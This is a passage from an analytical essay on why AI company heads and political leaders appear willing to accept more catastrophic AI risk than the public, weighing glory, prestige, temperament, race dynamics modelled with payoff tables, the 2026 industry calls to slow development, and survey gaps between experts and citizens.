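A company head who let a rival launch superintelligence first could still live to see its cures and share in the prosperity, but the rival would get the credit. A wish for glory is therefore a more direct reason to hurry than the other motives are. In a footnote, Bostrom mentions "glory, profit, influence" as reasons some people might have for hurrying. He adds that those who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profit and glory, but he treats who gains what as outside the paper's scope.

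Even a modest wish for glory could affect the timing of a launch. Suppose that a company head with Anna's values can launch now at a 10% risk, or let a more careful rival launch next year at an 8% risk. Without glory, launching now has an expected value of zero for her (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9), and the rival's launch has an expected value of 0.2 (0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 9), so she should let the rival launch. But if being first is worth more than about 0.22 to her, less than a quarter of the value she places on success itself, she will launch now. Glory would have to be worth 1.25 to raise the highest risk she would accept from 10% to 20%, so a wish for glory too weak to make her accept a much larger risk can still change who launches and when.

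When xAI presented its model Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. This comes closer than most remarks by decision-makers to giving a personal reason for accepting the risk. But wanting to see superintelligence is different from wanting to create it, and any curious person might want to see it. It was also an offhand remark at a product launch, so it is weak evidence of how he makes decisions about xAI's training runs.

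Concern for legacy can favour caution too. A leader who cared only about how people in 200 years would remember him would have every reason to avoid extinction, since no one would be left to remember him. After a smaller disaster, survivors could blame him. He could also become famous for holding back a dangerous system, which may be easier than being first when several companies are close together. It is unclear from the companies' record which kind of fame their heads prefer. OpenAI's decision to call off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra could reflect a wish to be remembered as careful, but it could also reflect a wish to stay in the lead without another scandal.

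### National prestige

National leaders describe the reward as going to their country. Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Trump's often-repeated line is that whoever wins AI wins. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan is more specific, predicting that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It also quotes Trump calling unchallenged technological dominance a national security imperative.

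If a country builds superintelligence first, millions of its people may feel some pride, but its head of government will get an unusually large share of the prestige and be named in the history books. Timing also matters more to a leader. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so if a slower and safer programme succeeded in 2031, a successor would announce it. A year's delay may therefore be worse for him than for a voter, who will benefit just as much under another president. The economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli use the term "political bias" for this kind of mismatch between what a leader stands to gain and lose and what the country does.

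But Gallup's survey found that ordinary people also care about their country leading in AI. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country may also benefit more than people elsewhere. Americans and their president seem to differ mainly in how much safety they would give up for the lead.

It is also hard to tell whether prestige or security is the motive. Trump could press on solely because he fears a Chinese lead. His other decisions don't settle the question. Cancelling the requirement to share safety test results did very little to help the United States win the AI race, so a general dislike of regulation explains it better than prestige does. A president who wanted glory could also seek it through an AI safety treaty with China, which would bring him credit before 2029 and would not require anyone to build superintelligence first.

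### Temperament and selection

Leaders may also accept more risk because of their personalities. Graham, Harvey and Puri (2013), in *Managerial Attitudes and Corporate Actions*, gave personality tests to chief executives and finance chiefs in the United States and abroad. They found that chief executives were much more tolerant of risk than members of the public of a similar age. Companies with more risk-tolerant chief executives made more acquisitions, and fast-growing companies were more likely to have such a chief executive.

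The executives were unusually optimistic as well. A press release about the research, Fuqua School of Business' *Study*, classes 80% of American chief executives as "very optimistic", compared with 65% of finance chiefs. Optimism differs from risk tolerance. An optimist, like Carl in the first example, may go ahead because he thinks catastrophe is unlikely, not because he accepts a high risk. Personal stakes can also make people underestimate a danger, so a difference in stakes could lead leaders and the public to disagree about how large the risk is.

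Graham and colleagues couldn't tell whether bold people become chief executives or the job makes people bold, but they suggest why companies might prefer bold candidates. Cautious managers dislike pay that depends on results, so motivating them with bonuses and shares costs more. The survey indeed found that risk-averse chiefs were more likely to receive most of their pay as salary. A company that wants to tie its chief's pay to its share price will therefore tend to hire someone who accepts more risk.

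Risking a company is different from risking one's life. Cain and McKeon come closer to studying willingness to risk one's life by looking at chief executives with private pilot's licences, since flying a small aircraft can kill the pilot. These executives ran riskier companies, and the way they were paid did not fully explain the difference. But flying as a hobby endangers only a few people, and someone who enjoys it might be horrified at the idea of taking a similar risk with everyone's lives.

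Other research suggests that executives' boldness depends on the gamble. *CEOs gamble with shareholders' money* (2015) describes a study by Christoph Schneider and Oliver Spalt, who found that the heads of conglomerates destroy shareholder value by investing too much in long shots, or projects with a small chance of a very large gain. Winning the AI race may be such a long shot. Risking extinction is the opposite kind of gamble, because people who go ahead expect a likely good outcome and a small chance of a terrible one. A taste for long shots could explain why someone starts an AI company, but it doesn't imply that they are comfortable with a 10% risk of death.

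Senior managers as a group can be quite cautious with small sums. Fortune (2012) reported on a quiz in which 1,106 of them chose between a certain $2,250 and a 50% chance of $5,250. Just over half took the certain payment and only 28% took the gamble, although the gamble was worth $375 more on average. Most of these managers were presumably not chief executives, whom Graham and colleagues found to be different from their finance chiefs. More fundamentally, *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* argues that managers don't make decisions by weighing probabilities and outcomes in the way decision theory describes. The break-even rule can show what a leader's choice implies, but the leader may have made that choice in a very different way.

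Politicians also describe themselves as bolder than their voters. Thomas, Heß and Wagner (2017), in *Reluctant to Reform?*, compared the German public with 175 members of the federal parliament and 106 ministry officials, and found both groups more willing to take risks than the public. On a scale from 0 to 10, members of parliament rated their general willingness to take risks at an average of 6.4, and the public at 4.8. The survey also reached 123 members of four state parliaments. When the researchers matched each politician with a citizen of the same sex and education and almost the same age, the politicians were still more willing to take risks in every area, including money, health and careers. They were also bolder than citizens with a strong interest in politics. Only about a quarter of those who received the questionnaire returned it, and some may have had their staff fill it in.

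An appetite for risk doesn't always lead to bold policy. Thomas and colleagues asked whether caution explained why German politicians so often fail to carry out major reforms. They concluded that it didn't, because the politicians were bolder than their voters. Other obstacles, such as people with the power to block a reform, must have held them back. Heads of AI companies who own a controlling stake face fewer such obstacles, so their appetite for risk may matter more than a legislator's.

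The University of Mannheim reports on a later experiment with 423 members of German parliaments and more than 1,000 citizens. The politicians took part anonymously, to remove pressure from parties and elections. For many of them, preventing the worst outcome mattered more than getting the best average result, and their values were similar to the citizens'. If that were true of the people who decide about AI, they should be especially careful about extinction, whatever they say about their willingness to take risks. But ordinary German legislators are very different from an American president or the founder of an AI company.

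Founders are a selected group, and general surveys don't capture this selection. Suppose that 1,000 engineers all believe superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, but differ in how much risk they would accept. Those who would accept at most 5% or 10% may take other jobs or campaign for a pause, while founders of AI companies will mostly come from those who would accept more than 20%. These founders would then accept more risk than the public even if they had no more to gain. Taking away their shares would do little to slow them down, and a successor chosen from the same group would probably make similar decisions.

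## The view that competition traps leaders who would rather slow down

A leader could share the public's caution and still build AI as fast as possible, because slowing down alone might only give a rival the lead. On this view, each company head would accept a slower pace if the others did too, but none expects that to happen. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the American companies this way in July, reporting that a growing number of people building AI thought progress might soon have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone.

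### Two games with the same result

Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers below show how good each result is for each company, counting profit, safety and everything else it cares about. Company A's number comes first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by slowing down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

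Now suppose that the companies like fast development. Racing together is worth 3 to each of them and slowing together only 2.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

Again, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. But these companies would turn down a joint slowdown, while the companies in the first table are trapped. An outsider sees the same conduct in both cases, and so can infer very little from it about how much risk a company's leaders would accept if they could choose the pace for everyone.

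Small changes to the payoffs can also remove the trap. If racing while the other company slowed down were so dangerous that it was worth only 2, each company would slow down as long as it expected the other to do the same, since slowing down together is worth 3. They would need confidence in each other, but no penalty for cheating. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the usual case for racing to build AI with human-level abilities implies a prisoner's dilemma, but disputes the payoffs. It argues that racers may overestimate the prize, that racing increases several risks, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. If this is right, leaders who feel trapped are partly mistaken about their own interests.

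### How much safety a race costs

Real companies can also race more or less carefully. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

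A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0, a team is as happy with a rival's victory as with its own. At e = 1, it finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. (Some people think a rival's victory would be even worse than a disaster, which the model does not allow for.)

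If the teams know one another's skill, the leading team chooses a safety level of

lead / e

or full safety if its lead is larger than e. Suppose that the leader is 0.3 ahead and e is 0.5. The formula gives a safety level of 0.6, and therefore a 40% risk of disaster. The rival could overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but it would then expect slightly less than 0.3, which is what it already gets from letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.6). If the leader were any more careful, overtaking would pay. At e = 1, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.3, and the risk is 70%.

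The next table gives the average risk of disaster, calculated from the model's assumptions. In the first three columns of results, a team that skips all precautions can make up for any difference in skill. In the last column, differences in skill can be four times as large.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing about skill | Each knows only its own skill | All know everyone's skill | The same, with larger differences in skill |
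|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% | 27% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% | 45% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because the leader is likely to have a closer rival. Enmity makes it more dangerous because teams will risk more to stop someone else from winning. *Racing to the precipice* finds that information increases the danger too, which its abstract calls surprising. A leader who sees a rival close behind knows that cutting safety would change the result, while a team that knows nothing about skill can't tell whether it would. But most of the increase comes when teams learn their own skill. At moderate enmity, learning their rivals' skill as well makes the race somewhat safer, because some leaders discover they are far enough ahead to be careful.

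Teams in this model are trapped in a race that leaves them worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. For two teams at full enmity, this is half the average safety level. Racing lowers that level to 1/3, so each team expects 1/6. If both could bind themselves to full safety, each would expect 1/2, three times as much.

A team that knows it is behind has less reason to join an agreement. At full enmity, it gets nothing from a rival's safe victory, so it has nothing to gain from an agreement that guarantees one. Trailing teams may also be the most dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this idea on human participants and found that falling behind led to unsafe development.

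Information about rivals' capabilities seems more useful once companies try to slow down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. A slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, presumably because neither firm can see whether the other is cheating.

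*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the pressure to race into impatience, the danger that a company imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. A company with no rivals could still hurry because it was impatient or because other people would bear most of the harm. When company heads blame competition, they are talking about the contest, which may be only part of what drives them.

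### Telling trapped leaders from willing ones

If offered a binding agreement to slow down together, a trapped company would accept because it would get 3 instead of 1, while a willing one would refuse because it would get 2 instead of 3. The agreement has to be binding because even a trapped company does better by breaking a promise that nobody enforces.

Even then, the answer can be misleading. A company in the lead may accept because a slowdown would keep it ahead, and a company that is behind may refuse because it would lose the chance to catch up. A head of government who wants a slowdown may still refuse because he doubts that anyone could check whether the other side was complying.

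Offering a joint slowdown is weaker evidence of what a company wants than accepting one. Suppose that calling for a joint slowdown improves a company's reputation by 0.2 on the scale in the tables. If its rivals accepted, a willing company would get 2 instead of 3, a loss of 1. It therefore gains by making the offer if it thinks the chance of acceptance is below 20%, so a conditional offer is weak evidence when everybody expects someone to refuse.

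Steps that a company takes alone are harder to explain as publicity. If its rival is racing, a trapped company loses 1 by slowing down alone, while a willing company loses 3. Neither would slow down if nothing outside the tables mattered, but a trapped company might take a small step for the sake of its principles or reputation, and a willing company would lose three times as much by taking the same step.

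### The offers of 2026

In April, Grace (2026) asked in *An easy coordination problem?* why Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI company DeepMind, couldn't simply agree to limit a risk they had all warned was huge and imminent. One obstacle is competition law. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from cooperation that clearly makes AI safer. An agreement among four companies would also leave out Meta and every developer in China. These are reasons the four might need governments to help, but they don't explain why companies would do nothing in the meantime.

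On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Most of them do not decide how fast their employers develop AI, but Amodei and some chief scientists and company co-founders also signed it, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI's acceleration. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing AI down.

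Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for future coordination and did not call for a change of pace now. Someone willing to race could therefore have signed without giving anything up. Critics summarised by The AI Daily Brief also complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could in theory stop itself. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter, and he wanted the government, not any one company, to hold the tools and make the decisions.

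Zuckerberg dissented in a *Wall Street Journal* article on the day of the letter, arguing that the main question was who would get to use superintelligence, not whether it would arrive, SmarterX reports. His argument may suggest that he is racing willingly. But Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of everyone else, and a company in Meta's position has less to gain from a slowdown, whatever its head thinks about risk.

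Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities, and proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access that its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
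- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thought even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time for safety research. No company could gain that much time alone. He later wrote that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. A delay of a year or two would therefore use up the American lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too. Amodei believes the United States could keep its lead, partly by restricting exports to China, but his plan depends heavily on those restrictions working.

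Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed that this was needed and promised that OpenAI would also accept outside evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk wrote that "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public.

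The headlines overstated these promises. A joint slowdown would require checking on companies, and evaluators make that easier, but they don't slow a company down. Musk's version would let companies keep racing to build better models in private. Amodei worried about those models because he feared that AI would speed up the development of its own successors.

### Washington and Beijing

Trump refused a slowdown, and the reaction in China was also hostile. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". A Chinese leader who wanted a slower pace could still have objected to the essay, because Amodei asked for both cooperation with China and restrictions on it.

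The talks between Trump and Xi in September fell short of a joint slowdown. In a footnote to his next essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and towards further cooperation. A hotline could help both countries respond to an accident and might build some trust, but it would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

Unlike a company head, Trump could propose a binding agreement himself. If only fear of China kept him from slowing down, he would have good reason to explore a deal, yet he has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. His conduct is more consistent with wanting to race than with feeling trapped. However, he may think China would cheat on any agreement, and no one has publicly offered him one that both sides could verify, so it is unclear whether he would accept it.

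### What has happened since October

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and its alignment with human intentions. The company said that no incident had caused the delay and that it would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller research projects continued.

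If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival is about three months, a six-week delay equals nearly half of it. But METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models at some kinds of task about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed.

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also released new models on September 22 and November 9, while it was talking about slowing down. It had earlier made a pledge that applied only if every rival joined in, which the writer had called "a pledge that never has to be kept".

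The same post also contains evidence that supports the company. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus for potential investors. A false statement there could have had legal consequences, so the writer believes the delay was real. Amodei also said holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead. OpenAI's training pauses, described earlier, also set that company back.

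Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the new delay was announced, WPXI reports. However, Tech Trenches notes that funds tracking the MSCI indexes had to buy the shares that day, so the price is a poor measure of what the delay cost.

Anthropic's other new rule is more like what a trapped company would do. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. He is prepared to accept a short delay alone and a much longer one if his rivals have to accept it too. But a company that wanted to race could do the same if it expected Congress not to act, since a 14-day delay is a small sacrifice.

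Amodei does not fit the first payoff table perfectly either, because he would like everyone to go somewhat slower but would not choose a complete halt, even a joint one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic helps create the pressure it complains about. The company tries to lead the industry so that others will copy its safety practices, but its lead encourages them to race.

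### Asking for a law

A law would bind companies that refused to join voluntarily, so asking for one is a more serious offer than promising to slow down if everyone else does. On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with companies required to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit. Hassabis supported a global agreement to keep humans in control of AI. Yet Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement 11 weeks after Amodei's September essay.

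David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out small competitors. Audits and risk assessments have fixed costs, which Anthropic can afford more easily than a start-up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was already winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company might well support a slowdown that kept it in the lead.

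Sacks's objection is weaker against the 60- to 90-day wait, which would apply mainly to the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic, and would give those behind them time to catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he does not want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection from competitors and courts would be unlikely to ask for either. Company heads can support the wait now in the belief that it will not become law. If a bill requiring it had a good chance of passing Congress, their lobbying for or against it would be much better evidence of what they want.

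## The view that the two sides mainly disagree about facts

The remaining explanation for the gap is that leaders and citizens want similar things from AI but expect different outcomes. They may disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how large the benefits would be, who would receive them, and what a slowdown would achieve.

Suppose a company head and a voter both judge an AI launch by its effect on an average citizen. Both value the benefits at 3 if they reach that citizen and at nothing if they don't, and both count catastrophe as a loss of 9. The company head is 90% sure that a success would benefit ordinary people, so his expected gain from a success is 2.7, and the highest risk he will accept is 2.7/(2.7 + 9), or 23%. The voter puts that chance at only one in three, which makes her expected gain 1 and her limit 10%. If he puts the probability of catastrophe at 12% and she puts it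 at 15%, he will accept the launch and she will reject it.

If they swapped their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, neither would change their mind, because 15% is still below his limit and 12% is still above hers. They are divided over who will benefit, which gets much less attention than the probability of catastrophe.

People can disagree just as sharply about what a slowdown would do. If both thought the risk was now 15%, the voter might expect a year's delay to cut it to 10%, while the company head might expect a less careful rival to take the lead and raise it to 18%. The company head would then oppose the delay to keep the risk low. A leader who feels trapped by competition is also relying on a forecast of what rivals will do, so competitive pressure and factual disagreement overlap as explanations.

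Neither person in these examples is greedy or reckless, although a real company head's stake in success might make him more optimistic than the evidence warrants.

### What experts and the public expect

In 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 US-based experts who had published on AI, and it released the comparison in 2025. According to Loakman and Lin's summary in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), the experts were far more optimistic than the public, particularly about medical care, the economy and education.

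Loakman and Lin ran their own survey in 2025 comparing AI practitioners with the public, mostly among Europeans. They recruited people through university email lists, industry contacts, social media and a website where people exchange surveys. After removing practitioners who rated their own knowledge of AI as low, they had 76 practitioners, from universities and industry, and 212 members of the public. This is a convenience sample, so its percentages describe only the people who answered.

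The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, questions panels of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). In a survey that began in April 2026, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

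| Question | Experts or practitioners | Public | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% | Pew |
| AI's effect on society is negative now | 46% | 83% | Loakman and Lin |
| AI's effect on society will be negative in future | 51% | 77% | Loakman and Lin |
| AI brings no net benefit in any area listed | 21% | 56% | Loakman and Lin |
| Median year for 80% success on eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2037 | Forecasting Research Institute |

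The first four rows support the factual account. People who work on AI expect more good from it, and under the break-even rule anyone who expects more good should accept more risk. But Pew also asked whether people worried more that the government would regulate AI too little or too much, and more than half of each group chose too little. The two groups differed by 39 points in optimism about AI's effect on the country, but hardly at all in worry about weak rules. Some experts may believe that the benefits depend on good rules.

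The last row is harder to fit into the argument, because the public expects AI to improve more slowly than experts do, yet most Americans already think it is moving too fast. The groups hardly differed about the near future, with medians of 3 to 3.5 hours for the end of 2026, but the superforecasters expected the eight-hour mark in 2028, even earlier than the experts did. If citizens came to share the experts' or superforecasters' forecasts, those who fear AI would have more reason to want a slowdown.

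Loakman and Lin argue that the differences can be reconciled, and that the public needs to become better informed while practitioners need to talk more to people outside the industry. Their results give only limited support to the idea that the public lacks information. Technology other than AI was the most common field of work among their public respondents, at 30%, and people in that field did not differ significantly from the other public respondents. But that group was only about 60 people, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

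Practitioners and the public also differed on a question about what should be allowed, rather than what will happen. About 31% of practitioners thought companies should be free to train models on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent, compared with 4% of the public. Two people can agree on what a company copied and still disagree about whether it needed permission. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may have a conflict of interest, since faster research can raise their pay. Even so, 64% of practitioners opposed the practice, as did 90% of the public.

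None of these comparisons covers the probability of catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked researchers about it in 2023, and the organisers of an event at Harvard University later put nearly the same question to their audience. Before the event, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median researcher said 5%, while the median audience member chose the 40–60% band. A difference that large could explain almost any disagreement about pace. However, people who attend a talk on AI risk are probably more worried than most, the question had changed slightly, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys.

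Wording can change such estimates considerably. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, selection and anchoring (the pull of whatever number people see first) among the weaknesses of expert surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem when it reported that the average expert on its panel saw a 23% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objected that the experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. An expert who was certain progress would be slow, but thought 23% of the panel would misjudge it, could have given the same answer. The institute corrected its report, according to a note on its *Introducing LEAP*.

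### Why researchers are a poor substitute for decision-makers

Most of the evidence about informed opinion comes from researchers, who do not decide how fast AI develops. The best-known series of surveys is by AI Impacts, which published its fourth round in September 2026. It had invited 19,874 people who published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied, in December 2024. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results.

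The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. If all of them had Anna's values and her 10% limit, about half would see no net gain in a launch and the other half would go ahead, so differences over facts are enough to divide even a single profession.

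But company heads do not seem to be the optimists in this group, judging by the risk estimates Amodei and Musk have given in public. If their beliefs explain why they go ahead, those beliefs must be about the benefits or about what a slowdown would achieve, unless their estimates have since fallen.

Such surveys tend to miss the people who work closest to the decision-makers. AI Impacts thinks its list probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the venues it drew the list from. Those researchers may well have different expectations. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and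 urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

Even a survey of company staff would not show what their employers think. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, used internal messages to describe a dispute that staff won against one of the company's leaders.

Surveys of people with formal power are rarer. In a poll of 119 chief executives at a Yale University summit, reported by CNN in June 2023, 42% said that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years and 58% said that this could never happen. The executives, most of whom ran companies outside the AI industry, disagreed about the danger as widely as researchers do. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and 2023 and found a mixture of concern, optimism and uncertainty, with majority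 support for government oversight. These views are closer to public opinion than to the White House's position, but local officials have little influence over the training of new models.

### How leaders respond to the same information

The factual account assumes that leaders react to evidence much as other people do. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer tested this assumption in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022). He collected studies in which researchers ran the same experiment on political elites and ordinary citizens. For example, some participants might read that a foreign threat is serious and others that it is minor. The difference between their answers measures the effect of the information. Across 162 pairs of effects, elites and citizens mostly responded similarly.

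If this holds for AI, news that the danger had doubled should make leaders and citizens more cautious by similar amounts, but it would not necessarily bring them to the same view. Suppose a worrying report lowers support for a launch from 80% to 60% among leaders and from 50% to 30% among the public. Support has fallen by 20 points in both groups, so the gap between them is still 30 points.

Kertzer also examined decades of foreign policy surveys in which elites and the public held different opinions. He traced many of these differences to the make-up of the two groups, such as their education and sex, rather than to the elites' special knowledge. This is evidence against a simple version of the factual account, in which leaders hold different opinions because they know more. If the same were true of AI, giving the public the same briefings as ministers would leave much of the gap.

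It is uncertain how far his results apply here. An AI company's founder differs from a member of parliament in wealth, temperament and personal stakes, and participants in an experiment have nothing to lose from their answers. A leader who responds sensibly to a hypothetical report may still resist real evidence that he should delay his own product.

### Informed people who want AI slower

Researchers' views on pace are a more direct test. If the public wanted a slowdown only because it knew too little about AI, few people who understand AI would want one.

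*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which presents AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, reports disagreement over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. About 35% of the researchers preferred a slower pace over the next five years, 27% the current pace and 38% a faster one. Hardly any Americans choose the faster option in polls, so knowing about AI, or working on it, was associated with more support for faster progress. Yet about a third of the researchers wanted slower progress, as most of the public does.

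A smaller survey suggests that this share may have grown. Between October 1 and 9, 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had contributed to papers on AI. Of these, 39.2% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. With so few respondents, chance could move the 55% who wanted a slowdown or a halt by about 10 points. The two surveys also asked different questions of different groups, so they can't establish a trend.

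Many of these researchers did not expect AI to turn out badly. In the Cybernews survey, 29% expected AI to have a somewhat or extremely negative effect on humanity in the long run, while 48.5% expected a good one. Even if everyone who expected harm wanted a slower pace or a halt, about a quarter of the sample must have wanted the same without expecting AI to be bad overall. They might think that a delay would make a good outcome better or more likely. People who try to reassure the public that AI will probably turn out well might therefore change fewer minds than they hope.

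None of this rules out the factual account, since researchers also disagree about the facts. A better test would compare two groups that expect the same future. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) came close, though on a different subject. It reports a May 2024 survey that asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI would be able to feel and perceive, as people and animals do. The two groups' forecasts did not differ significantly. The median researcher put the chance at 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, while the median member of the public put it at 30% and 60%.

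Although the public and researchers expected much the same thing at much the same time, they differed a great deal over what to do. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems and 31% disagreed, compared with 17% and 59% of researchers. Two-thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate immediately, while researchers split 41% to 40%.

Part of that difference could still come from beliefs. Among the public, 59% thought that AI with feelings would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without them, compared with 46% of researchers. That 13-point gap is smaller than the 24-point gap over whether anyone should build AI with feelings, so a difference in values, or researchers' dislike of limits on their own work, could also contribute.

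People inside the companies also draw different conclusions from similar knowledge. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss and said companies could stop on their own. The interviews show that people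 who know the technology well can still want its makers to stop, but they don't show how common the interviewees' views are, because Palisade found these people through its own contacts and members of safety teams are over-represented.

### What Altman thinks the public fears

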